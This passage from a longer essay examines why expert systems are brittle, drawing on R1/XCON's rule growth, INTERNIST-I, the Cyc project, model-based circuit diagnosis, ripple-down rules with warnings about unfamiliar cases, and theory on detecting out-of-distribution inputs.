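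Somebody still has to discover the exception. Bobrow and Stefik (1987) replied in *Searching Beyond Reason* that McDermott had not gone far enough, because builders cannot simply add facts and rely on logic to combine them. "It takes knowledge to add knowledge", they wrote. Their method was to build a program early, let an expert work with it, and look for cases where its conclusions differ from the expert's. This way, a builder learns about dry planks when somebody who knows boats sees the program approve a boat that will leak.

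## Does adding more knowledge cure brittleness?

When an expert points out that a dried-out boat will leak, the system's builders can add a rule about it. If they keep adding such corrections for long enough, failures may become rare. The builders of R1 and INTERNIST-I tried this for years, each within one field. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the common sense that all fields rely on.

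### R1 after its first demonstration

In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of logic) described how R1 grew. His prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so handling special situations had taken about twice as many rules as the basic task.

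McDermott found the missing knowledge by showing R1's output to Digital's configuration experts. When they objected, he asked in which situations R1's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. One conversation often led to several rules, because the problem reminded the expert of related problems. The rules were easy to add because, when two rules apply and one matches everything the other does and more, R1's engine uses the more specific one. A builder could therefore write an exception as a separate rule, much as McCarthy wanted to do in logic.

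The experts were less reliable about what they had left out. McDermott wrote conventional code for two of the subtasks because the experts swore they had told him everything relevant to those, but they were wrong.

In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's configurations for Digital's 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which were in details finer than the human staff worked out, and Digital put the program to use. People at Digital expected it to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly soon. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

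The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: missing rules, incorrect rules, wrong data about a part, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. R1's rules and data were therefore at fault in roughly 24 percent of orders, including about 8 percent where a rule was missing. McDermott attributed this to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Fifty orders had been too few to reveal which rules were missing.

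R1 grew from about 500 rules to 850 in the second half of 1980, but only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The rest gave R1 new abilities. For example, R1 had assumed that the cabinets stood in a straight line in an endlessly long room, so it could not work out the lengths of some cables. Another 100 or so rules let it use a description of the customer's room. R1 also completed any incomplete order by adding the missing parts, as its designers had intended, but the factories preferred to assemble what they had while someone asked the customer about the rest.

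Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) describe the program's later growth at Digital, where it was called XCON.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite | McDermott |
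| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all Digital's US assembly plants | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the US | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under construction | Soloway and colleagues |

The number of rules in R1 fell in 1980 because McDermott's group rewrote the program in a newer version of its language. Adding knowledge piece by piece had left redundant rules and groups of special rules that one general rule could replace. The work took about four person-months, and McDermott expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

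By 1987, about half of the program's 6,200 rules changed every year. Soloway and colleagues considered its performance satisfactory but found it harder and harder to change. Digital was writing the successor in a new language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. Digital's first maintenance team, mostly engineers who were not AI specialists, needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over.

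Adding knowledge worked for R1. According to Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved Digital an estimated 25 million dollars a year. That accuracy is a large improvement on faults in about a quarter of orders, even if the two measures are not quite comparable.

The yearly changes are harder to interpret. If a rule changes because Digital has released a new disk drive, that is not a sign of brittleness, because a human configurer would also have to learn about the drive. The figure of one half includes both such updates and repairs. AT&T faced a similar rate of change with some of its telephone equipment. Its engineers stored the product knowledge as descriptions that software could check for contradictions, and they found these much easier to maintain. This suggests that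 the form of R1's rules caused some of its maintenance work.

### INTERNIST-I and the whole of internal medicine

Digital could list its parts, but the builders of INTERNIST-I wanted to cover all of internal medicine. In the book version of their evaluation, *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, they wrote that they started with the whole field because nobody had successfully adapted a program for a limited domain to more general use.

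*INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports the test that the Dreyfus brothers later cited. At the time, the program covered about 500 diseases and some 3,550 symptoms, signs and test results.

Winograd's figure of 75 percent for the successor program, CADUCEUS, looks less poor beside that test, in which INTERNIST-I found 58 percent of the diagnoses and the hospital's clinicians found 65 percent, though the two sets of cases were probably different. Winograd's count of 500 disease profiles matches the 1982 count, which suggests that coverage had grown little since.

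Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use, and most of the faults they listed were not missing diseases. It could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, and it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause. If a rash appears before a drug is given in one patient and after it in another, a program that ignores the order may attribute both rashes to the drug. Adding the 50 diseases Myers wanted would not correct this, because the builders would have to change how the program describes every disease it already has.

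Harry Pople's first, more ambitious version of the program reasoned from the causes of disease, as Davis would later recommend. The team abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. It also could not settle on an answer if a patient had two unrelated diseases, or one finding that no disease explained. More knowledge of causes had made the program slower and, in such cases, useless. In the 1980s the group turned its knowledge base into Quick Medical Reference, a tool that physicians consulted while making the diagnosis themselves.

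### Cyc and the knowledge behind all fields

Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they had nothing to fall back on when their specialized rules didn't cover a case. If someone describes a rusty car to a program that diagnoses skin diseases, it may conclude that the car has measles, since nothing in its rules excludes cars. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a remedy in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 conference paper they expanded in 1991. Their "breadth hypothesis" is that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with distant fields.

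McCarthy's cholera patient shows how this might work. Imagine MYCIN with a large store of general knowledge:

1. The medical rules recommend two weeks of tetracycline.
2. The program knows that a treatment is useless if the patient dies before it works, so it checks what else is happening to the patient.
3. It knows that diarrhoea removes water from the body and that people die if they lose too much water.
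4. It concludes that the patient needs fluids now, although no rule about cholera mentions them.

Unlike a remark attached to the cholera entry, these general facts would also help with other diseases that cause dehydration. If no general fact applied, the program could look for an analogy, such as comparing the patient to a leaking tank that someone has to keep filling during the repair.

*Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (Lenat, 2017) gives examples of typical entries, such as that a person who owns something owns its parts, or that people are likely to be angry with someone who steals from them. Readers use the second fact to work out that Sam is the thief in "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch". If "so" replaces "because", Fred becomes the thief. The grammar hardly changes, so a program needs to know something about theft and anger to understand both sentences.

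Such general facts conflict when a program combines them carelessly. For example, vampires do not exist, but Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team gave up trying to keep the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into contexts called microtheories. The first fact belongs in a context about the real world and the second in a context about the novel *Dracula*. In logical notation, ist(c, p) means that statement p is true in context c. A context can inherit statements from more general ones, so the novel's context can still contain the fact that a stake is made of wood. The engine answers a question using the statements in one context and those it inherits.

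This is close to the theory of contexts that McCarthy hoped for in his reply to Winograd. A builder can let "eating" mean one thing in a context for surgery and another in a context for anorexia, and the engine will not mix the two by accident. But the engine still needs a way to select the right context for each patient. A patient with anorexia who is about to have an operation belongs to both, so somebody has to write a rule for her case or choose between the contexts.

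### Forecasts, size and cost

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 1990 he and his colleagues were describing a knowledge base on the order of 100 million axioms, 400 times as many. They expected Cyc to have enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn mainly by reading, with people helping when it ran into difficulties. In 1995 Lenat reported that a century of human labour had gone into about a million hand-written axioms, and people were still doing most of the work.

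In 2017, Lenat gave Cyc's size as 15 million rules and assertions. In *Cyc* (2025), an essay written as an obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu put the final figures at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Liu considers the project a failure and takes that as evidence against building general intelligence out of logic.

By Liu's figures, Cyc took nearly six times the labour estimated in 1986 and contains 120 times as many entries, but it never reached the point where it could acquire knowledge by reading instead of hand-coding. Each entry cost about seven dollars, which is not much for a fact that may be useful in thousands of situations, and language models that draft rules could lower the price further. A more serious problem than the cost was that nobody knew how many entries would be enough. The target rose from 250,000 to 100 million within four years, and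 neither number was based on measurements of how failures fell as knowledge grew.

### What Cyc could do

Cyc did find uses, including a system that Lenat's company Cycorp built for the Cleveland Clinic. It turned medical researchers' questions in English into database searches, such as a search for patients who had had a certain operation and then a certain infection. Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues reported in *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (2010) that the system had required extending Cyc's knowledge base by only about 2 percent. That is the best evidence that general knowledge written for no particular purpose can save work in a new field. The medical researchers could look at the first results and rephrase a question that Cyc had misread, so the system did not have to interpret every question correctly.

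In another project, for the US National Library of Medicine, Cyc suggested chains of causes that might explain correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases. Some links in these chains could be tested against patient data, which helped to separate causes from coincidences. Lenat did not say how many of the suggestions held up.

He did write that Cyc could answer "trillions of trillions of trillions of queries". It is easy to reach a number that large by combining general rules with long lists of things they apply to. The number does not measure how often Cyc would correctly answer a question somebody wanted to ask.

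Outsiders had few chances to test Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a list of everyday questions. In a prepared demonstration, Cyc searched a small set of captioned pictures for "someone relaxing" and chose one of men holding surfboards, which required some general knowledge about beaches and leisure. When Pratt turned to his own questions, he soon found facts that Cyc lacked. A single visit can't measure Cyc's overall coverage, and Cyc later grew a great deal, but the visit shows how uneven coverage can be after ten years of work.

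In Project Halo, Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to encode 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. The teams came from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and the research institute SRI International with its partners. After about four months of encoding, their programs had to answer exam questions that the teams had not seen, and explain the answers. *Project Halo* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) reports that all three programs did about as well as the median human candidate. Encoding the syllabus cost around 10,000 dollars per page.

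The teams had agreed beforehand on a list of kinds of failure so that they could compare what went wrong. All three programs had errors in how they modelled chemistry. Encoders had sometimes written down something false, sometimes overlooked an assumption that chemists make, and sometimes made the knowledge too general or too detailed for the question. The organisers concluded that chemists should take a direct part in the encoding. On this evidence, the main obstacle was getting the knowledge right, which is an engineering problem.

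Halo supports Lenat's larger idea much less. The other two teams had no store of general knowledge on Cyc's scale, yet their programs performed at broadly the same level. Perhaps an examination on 70 known pages requires little common sense. The examination was a fair test of whether people can encode a syllabus, but like the MYCIN trial, it covered only the field the builders had prepared for. A test of the breadth hypothesis would have to include questions from outside the syllabus.

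### Smith's objection

Brian Cantwell Smith thought no amount of knowledge would be enough in the form Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), his review of their paper, he argued that what a representation means depends partly on how and where someone uses it, and that this context always includes more than the system represents.

One of his examples, which Winograd and Flores had also used, is the word "water" in the question "Is there any water in the refrigerator?" A thirsty person is asking about something to drink. A person who stores photographic plates there may be asking about moisture, and then the water in an eggplant matters. An encyclopedia's worth of facts about water, including its formula and boiling point, would not determine which one the person means.

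Lenat could reply that the builders should add the missing knowledge. Cyc could have a context for thirst, in which "water" means drinkable water in a container, and another for storing things that moisture damages. This reply is probably right for any particular misunderstanding a critic raises.

Smith answered that the addition is itself a representation, whose meaning depends on more context, much as in Winograd's regress. Builders can add any given piece of context, but it does not follow that they can add all of it, just as a person who can count to any given number cannot finish counting.

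Smith was right about this, but as with Winograd's regress, what is left over need not cause many errors. Smith's argument implies that Cyc could never be complete, but Lenat needed it only to become reliable enough. Smith did establish that the number of entries is a poor measure of progress, because two knowledge bases of the same size can differ greatly in how often their users mean what the builders meant.

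### A limit, a rising cost or unfinished work

The three explanations imply different results as a knowledge base grows. If there is a limit of principle that matters in practice, the failure rate on new cases should level off while still unacceptably high, and many of the remaining failures should occur even though the program contains the relevant facts. If upkeep is the obstacle, failures should keep falling, but each repair should take longer and break more cases that used to work. If the builders stopped too early, failures should still have been falling when the work ended, and each repair should have taken about as much work as earlier ones.

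R1 fits the second pattern best. It became accurate enough to satisfy Digital while its rules became harder to change, although the company could reduce that difficulty by rewriting them. INTERNIST-I did worse than the experts partly because it could not represent time or anatomy. Fixing that would have required a redesign, which is harder than adding diseases but not necessarily impossible.

The claim that work on Cyc stopped short is now hard to defend, because the project lasted about forty years and used far more labour than its founder first thought necessary. Its 30 million entries are less than a third of the 1990 target, but its defenders have no evidence that the remaining 70 million would have cured the brittleness. Liu's conclusion goes too far in the other direction. Cyc published too few measurements to establish a limit of principle, and progress would also be slow if common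 sense were simply very large. The record does justify doubting that hand-written general knowledge can cure brittleness with an amount of labour that anyone is willing to fund.

A fairly simple experiment could have settled more. Each year, the builders would draw several hundred new cases at random from the program's field of use, including its edges, and test the program on them before repairing anything. They would record whether each failure came from a missing fact, a missing term or a misreading of facts already present, and how many hours the repair took. They would also rerun every case with the general knowledge switched off. If the two scores were the same, that would be strong evidence against Lenat's hypothesis. If general knowledge helped, but the failure rate had stopped falling and misreadings caused a growing share of the failures, the results would support Smith's view.

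## Can a system notice that a case is outside its knowledge?

Gaps in a system's knowledge do less harm if the system can detect when they matter. Suppose two programs each contain the right treatment for 95 patients in 100. One recommends a treatment for all 100 and is wrong about five, while the other refers those five to a physician. The second is far safer, although it contains no more medical knowledge. Cyc's builders tried to supply missing knowledge. Recognising that it is missing may be easier, because a program can stop without having the right answer.

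To notice that a case is outside its knowledge, a system needs some sign that the case is unusual. Researchers have mostly relied on observations that contradict the system's predictions, or on differences between the new case and earlier ones.

### Diagnosis without a list of faults

MYCIN's rules record what experts have learned about things going wrong. A builder can instead describe how a device works when it has no faults, and have the program treat any departure as evidence of a fault. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines this approach precisely. The builder states what each component does unless it is "abnormal", a term Reiter borrowed from McCarthy. A diagnosis is a set of components that would make the observations possible if they were abnormal and all the others were normal. The set must also be minimal, so that no component can be dropped from it.

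The standard example is a small circuit that de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, used to explain their program, the General Diagnostic Engine. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each multiply 2 by 3 and should produce 6. Adder A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds the results of M2 and M3, so both adders should produce 12. An engineer measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2. The program reasons as follows:

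1. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would produce 12. It produces 10, so at least one of {M1, M2, A1} is faulty. Such a set is called a conflict.
2. Suppose that M1, M3, A1 and A2 all work. M1 produces 6, so A1 can reach 10 only if M2 produces 4. M3 produces 6, so A2 should then produce 4 + 6 = 10. It produces 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict.
3. A diagnosis must contain at least one member of each conflict. M1 belongs to both, and so does A1, so either could be the only faulty part. M2 belongs only to the conflict in step 1, so it needs a partner from the other one, which can be M3 or A2.

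The minimal diagnoses are therefore {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. If M2 and M3 are both faulty, for example, M2 might produce 4 and M3 might produce 8, which would give the 10 and 12 that the engineer measured. The correct result at A2 also narrows the diagnosis, because it shows that M2 cannot be the only faulty part.

Reiter proved that, as in step 3, the diagnoses are always exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every conflict. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that his published procedure for finding them could miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version with a proof.

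The General Diagnostic Engine also recommends what to measure next. If each part has, say, a one in 100 chance of being faulty, a single fault is about 100 times as likely as a particular pair of faults. The most useful place to measure is therefore the wire from M1 to A1. A reading of 4 there would suggest that M1 is faulty, and a reading of 6 would suggest that A1 is.

The builders did not have to specify that a multiplier might turn 2 × 3 into 4. This removes some of what Winograd called gaps of anticipation, because builders need to describe only how each part works, not all the ways it can fail. But the program will also consider physically impossible failures. Reiter's theory allows builders to list the ways a type of component can fail, which rules out the impossible failures but also any real ones they forgot to list.

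Reiter meant the theory to cover medicine as well as circuits. One of his sample rules is that an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute. A trained runner's heart may beat 50 times a minute at rest, so a program with this rule would report a fault in a healthy person. Physicians have to work out what is normal for each patient, because no designer has specified it as one has for a circuit. The method also works only when an observation contradicts what the program predicts. In McCarthy's cholera case, MYCIN made no prediction about how the patient would respond to treatment, so even the patient's decline would not have contradicted it.

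### A wire missing from the diagram

The engine can treat only the components in its description as possible causes of a fault. Sometimes a splash of solder joins two neighbouring pins on a circuit board, which engineers call a bridge. Every component may then be sound, and the fault is a connection that is not in the diagram.

*Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983) describes how a program handled a bridge, an unintended connection between wires, in a circuit that adds binary numbers. The circuit gave 36 as the sum of 21 and 19 instead of 40, and the program found three parts that could each explain the error. To narrow these down, Davis chose a second test, adding 1 and 19, and the circuit gave 4 instead of 20. Only two parts could explain this result, and neither was among the original three, so no single faulty part could account for both errors.

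At this point the program dropped the assumption that the diagram was right and looked for a bridge. In circuits of this type, if one of two bridged wires carries a 0, it pulls the other down to 0. The program therefore looked for two points where the first was wrongly 0 while the second was correctly 0 in one test, and the reverse was true in the other. It used a plan of the board to reject pairs of points whose pins were not next to each other. Two possible bridges remained, and Davis found the real one by adding 0 and 4, then 4 and 0.

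The program detected the error in its description only because it had first assumed a single fault. The General Diagnostic Engine allows any number of faults, so it could have diagnosed a fault in one part from each list without reaching a contradiction. In Reiter's theory, a diagnosis exists whenever the observations are consistent with the description. If the description covers only how working parts behave, the program can explain almost any observation by assuming that enough parts are broken. This lets it handle unforeseen faults, but it also hides mistakes in the description.

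Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, pointed out that a list of suspects can be complete for the model but incomplete for the device. They noted that a fault outside the model typically looks like several faults at once or a fault that comes and goes. An engineer who gets such a diagnosis should therefore consider whether the model is wrong. This sign is not conclusive, though, because parts do sometimes fail together.

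Adding every possible connection to the model would not solve the problem. Parts also affect one another through heat, magnetic fields and their shared power supply. Two gates on a chip may have no noticeable effect on each other through the power supply, but all the gates together may draw enough current to make the voltage fluctuate. Davis saw that if the model includes every path by which one part can affect another, almost every part becomes a suspect, but if it leaves out a path, the program cannot diagnose any fault that depends on it.

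He proposed trying simple models first and moving to more complicated ones only after a contradiction. He suggested starting with the failure of a single part, then considering bridges, multiple faults, timing errors and finally mistakes in the design itself. A good engineer works this way, but someone still has to think of the kinds of fault and put them in order. Davis and Hamscher (1988) concluded in *Model-Based Reasoning* that researchers knew how to diagnose a fault from a given model but not how to choose the right model.

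Later work extended the ordinary method to cover bridges. In *Modeling when connections are the problem*, de Kleer (2006) treated each connection as a component that can fail by shorting to another. This required only one extra component per connection, whereas an earlier proposal had required one for every place where a short might occur, a number that grew with the square of the circuit's size. His program diagnosed circuits of up to 500 components in less than a minute, and in the smallest circuit, a single wrong output narrowed the 66 possible shorts to nine. Engineers had thus supplied a missing term with a reasonable amount of computation, for a kind of fault they already knew about. The new model still excluded other kinds, such as a fault in one part that damages another.

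### Correcting a system one case at a time

Pathologists have no wiring diagram of a patient. Paul Compton of the University of New South Wales helped to develop ripple-down rules, a method in which experts correct a system while they are using it. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, explain how this works. An invented example from thyroid testing shows the steps:

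1. The system has a rule that a high level of the hormone TSH suggests an underactive thyroid. It also stores the case that led a pathologist to write the rule.
2. A new patient has a high TSH level but already takes thyroid hormone. The system suggests an underactive thyroid, and the pathologist rejects this because the patient's dose is probably too low.
3. The system lists the differences between the new patient and the stored case. The pathologist selects the one that matters, which is that the new patient takes thyroid hormone.
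4. The system attaches an exception to the original rule and stores the new case with it.

The exception can affect only cases that reach the original rule. In a later version of the method, several rules can apply to one case, so a new rule might affect stored cases anywhere in the system. The expert must then add conditions until the new rule no longer applies to any of these cases. Compton and colleagues were surprised that experts usually managed this after looking at only two or three of the cases.

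Winograd warned that repairing one rule may break cases that used to work. Ripple-down rules prevent this for the stored cases, though not for every case the system has handled. They also rely less on the expert's ability to state general rules, since the pathologist in the example only has to explain why one patient differs from another.

*Peirs* (Edwards, Malor and colleagues, 1993) describes a system built this way to interpret chemical pathology reports. Difficulty maintaining the rules had held back earlier attempts, so the pathologists maintained this system's rules themselves. Compton and colleagues add that the experts built it without help from a specialist in knowledge-based systems, while the laboratory was already using it routinely.

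The method later became a commercial product called RippleDown. Beamtree (2023), the company that sells it, reports on 185 knowledge bases that 12 laboratories used between April and September 2011. The knowledge bases processed over 7.5 million reports and released 85.4 percent without a person checking them. They held back the other 1.1 million or so because they did not recognise the pattern of results or because a pathologist had written a rule requesting a check. This shows that laboratories can make large-scale use of a system that holds back some cases for a person to check. The 85.4 percent figure, which comes from the vendor, does not measure how many of the released reports were wrong.

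### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Experts can correct only the errors they notice. If they read every report, they find more errors, but the system saves them little work. Compton's group therefore wanted the system to warn experts when a case looked unfamiliar, a behaviour the group called "prudence".

One method records the values of the cases that have followed each path through the rules. If all the earlier patients on a path were between 20 and 70 years old, a 75-year-old on that path triggers a warning. If the expert accepts the system's conclusion for the new patient, the system extends the range to 75. If the expert rejects it, the system adds an exception, which starts its own record with the new patient's values.

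A system that compares each new case with earlier cases given the same conclusion can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule to prevent. Compton and colleagues mention the well-known story of an expert system that concluded from laboratory results that a man was pregnant. If all earlier patients given that conclusion were women, "male" would be a new value and the comparison would trigger a warning, even without a rule that men do not become pregnant.

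Because the method checks each value separately, it can miss a strange combination of ordinary values. Suppose one path has handled both babies and elderly patients, with heart rates from 50 to 150. A resting heart rate of 140 is normal for a baby but worrying in an 80-year-old, and the system would not warn about either. The builders also have to judge which differences between cases might matter, because every case is unfamiliar in some respect. If they leave patients' identification numbers in the data, for example, every case counts as new and the system warns about all of them.

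Researchers tested the method by building systems gradually and recording how many errors came with a warning. They first rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. In later tests, they replaced the human expert with a simulated one, another program built for the same field that checked each conclusion and supplied the corrections. One of these tests used 21,822 thyroid cases from the Garvan Institute in Sydney, with 60 possible conclusions.

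Richard Dazeley and Byeong-Ho Kang of the University of Tasmania tried a different method in a paper in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004). In their system, a case can follow several paths through the rules at once. A small neural network learns which combinations of paths have led to conclusions that the expert accepted, and the system warns when a combination is unusual. It can therefore detect some strange combinations that a check on single values would miss. Dazeley and Kang tested it with a simulated expert and randomly generated data.

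| Test | Errors that came with a warning | Cases that received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 600 medical rules, rebuilt by hand | All | About 40 percent |
| Garvan thyroid data, simulated expert | About 92 percent | 17 percent |
| Dazeley and Kang's random data, simulated expert | 97.73 percent | Under 8 percent |

The Garvan system's conclusions were wrong in 26 of every 1,000 cases. For those 1,000 cases, the system would issue 170 warnings, of which about 24 would be for real errors and 146 would be false alarms. An expert who checked only the cases with warnings would read about a sixth of the reports and find more than nine-tenths of the errors. That would save a lot of work, but somebody would still have to accept missing about two errors in every 1,000 cases.

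As a system improves, false alarms become a larger share of its warnings. Suppose the error rate fell to a tenth of what it was, while the method remained equally good at telling right conclusions from wrong ones. In 10,000 cases, the method would catch about 24 of 26 errors but also raise about 1,500 false alarms, so only one warning in 63 would be for a real error. People tend to ignore alarms that are nearly always false, so the warnings may be least useful when errors are rarest.

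Dazeley and Kang's system caught more errors with fewer warnings, but on easier data. They assumed that the expert was perfectly consistent and that the kinds of case did not change over time. Their simulated expert also checked every case, with or without a warning, and the network learned from all the results. In a real laboratory, an expert who relied on the warnings would not see the missed errors, so the network could not learn from them. The test cases came from the same random process as the training cases, so none came from outside the field. The test therefore measured how well the system recognised gaps in its rules for that one field. Dazeley and Kang called the results preliminary and said that tests with real users should follow.

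### Knowing that something may be missing

The proof about fixed vocabularies implies that none of these methods can warn about a case whose description exactly matches that of a familiar one. The log entry for the worm-eaten boat, for example, contradicts no expectation and contains no new value. A program might still be able to reason that its vocabulary could be leaving something out. Economists met this problem when they tried to describe people who are "unaware" of a possibility, meaning that they have never thought of it.

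Economists usually model knowledge by listing all the states the world might be in. An event is a set of these states, so "the hull has worms" is the set of all states in which it does. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that such a model has no room for unawareness. They began with three plausible conditions:

- If you are unaware of an event, you do not know that it has happened, and you do not know that you do not know.
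- You never know of a particular event that you are unaware of it.
- If you are unaware of an event, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

They added an assumption about knowledge: that everyone knows any event that is true in every state, for example that an oar is either broken or not. Now suppose that a ferryman is unaware of worms. The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. By the third condition, he is unaware of being unaware of worms.
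2. By the first condition, applied to this unawareness, he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of worms.
3. By the second condition, it is true in every state that he does not know he is unaware of worms. By the added assumption, he therefore knows this.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the ferryman cannot be unaware of worms. The same proof works for any other event.

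Dropping the added assumption does not help much. If we assume instead that a person who knows one event also knows every event that follows from it, then anyone who is unaware of even one event knows nothing, as Dekel and his co-authors proved.

The difficulty comes from step 3. The model treats two statements as the same event if they are true in the same states. A trivial statement about oars is then the same event as a complicated statement about the ferryman's unawareness of worms, so he cannot know one without knowing the other. A model that distinguishes the two statements can avoid the contradiction. The theorem therefore applies to one common way of representing knowledge, in which a fixed list of states is supposed to contain every possibility. It does not prove that programs can never recognise their limits. The General Diagnostic Engine has a similar weakness. It divides all its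 probability among sets of listed components, so it gives bridges no probability if they are not in its description.

Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo developed a logic that avoids the problem in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2006). Their logic records which statements an agent is aware of, and the agent explicitly knows a statement only if he is aware of it. If A stands for awareness and X for explicit knowledge, the formula X(∃p ¬A p) means that the agent explicitly knows there is a statement p that he is unaware of. He can know this without being able to name one. McCarthy wanted programs to have a similar ability when he asked for a way to express that something else was wrong with the boat.

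In this first version, an agent could not be unsure whether he was aware of everything. Halpern and Rêgo later allowed this doubt by letting the vocabulary vary between possible worlds. They had also proved that no procedure can decide the validity of every formula in the original logic.

Knowing that something may be missing helps with general precautions. If a ferry company expects that it has overlooked some way a boat can fail, it can put life jackets on every boat. But that expectation applies equally to all its boats, so it does not help the company decide which one to inspect.

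### When can a program learn to spot the unfamiliar?

To recognize an unfamiliar case, a program has to learn how familiar cases differ from the rest. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and it matters for many learned systems, including language models that answer when they should decline. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when programs can learn to do this.

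In this setting, a program trains only on labelled examples of familiar classes. It then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases and must classify the familiar ones and mark the others as unfamiliar. Detection is learnable if some training method, given enough examples, comes as close as we like to the best result its type of classifier could achieve. The method must do this for every situation in a specified range, without being told which one it faces.

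Fang and colleagues proved that this can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. To see why, suppose that a certain pattern of test results occurs in 10 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones:

| Unfamiliar cases in 1,000 | Familiar cases with the pattern | Unfamiliar cases with the pattern | Best decision for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 5 | Treat as familiar |
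| 500 | 50 | 250 | Mark as unfamiliar |

The training examples contain only familiar cases, so they look the same in both situations. No training method can use them to tell which decision is better, and collecting more does not help.

Detection can also be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the classifier can draw only boundaries of limited complexity, those boundaries may be unable to separate the unfamiliar cases from the familiar ones. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved a related result in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), that no method can guarantee to do better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar cases are relevant.

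Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, it is learnable when the number of possible descriptions is finite, familiar and unfamiliar cases never share a description, and the classifier is flexible enough to draw any boundary. The program can then accept the descriptions it has seen and mark all others as unfamiliar. With enough examples, it will have seen nearly all the common descriptions of familiar cases.

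However, a system may need far more cases than anyone can collect. MYCIN's vocabulary allows so many combinations of values that patients with ordinary infections would keep presenting new combinations, each causing a false alarm. Compton's method reduces this problem by checking each value separately, but for the same reason it misses strange combinations.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and several of the same colleagues extended the theory to a different measure of success, how well a program ranks unfamiliar cases above familiar ones. This measure does not depend on how common unfamiliar cases are, so it avoids the difficulty in the table. But they proved that detection is still impossible in some situations with it.

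Builders who want reliable warnings therefore have to assume something about the unfamiliar cases they expect. This still requires anticipation, but it can take less knowledge than writing rules for those cases. For example, a laboratory that has tested only adults may expect to receive samples from newborns eventually. It can check whether such samples trigger a warning before anyone knows how the system should interpret them.

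## Do systems that learn escape the limit?

Hand-written rules fail on cases nobody anticipated, and even a warning about unfamiliar cases depends on guessing what they will be like. A learned system learns its behaviour from examples, so its builders do not have to state what experts know or list every exception. Most learned systems are neural networks, which are made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the desired outputs for the examples. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next.

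### What Winograd and the Dreyfuses expected

In the essay that Informatica reprinted, Winograd wrote that two faults of rule-based systems, blindness and domain limitation, "need not apply" to a system that has developed through situated experience. He did not include gaps of anticipation and gave no reason, but experience can be as patchy as a set of rules. A system that has never encountered an acid spill with rain leaking in may handle one no better than a system whose rule writer never thought of it. Winograd also called the neural network approach of his day unproved and thought its models usually relied on representations as simplistic as those of older programs.

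The Dreyfus brothers welcomed neural networks because a designer can build one without a theory of the field. But they expected the problem of common sense to return in another form. A network has to treat new cases like the examples of the same type, but the examples do not determine which cases are of the same type. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number is double the last, but with 7 if the steps grow by one each time. People mostly agree on which continuations are reasonable, but a network may follow a different rule, and its designers will not notice until a new case reveals the difference.

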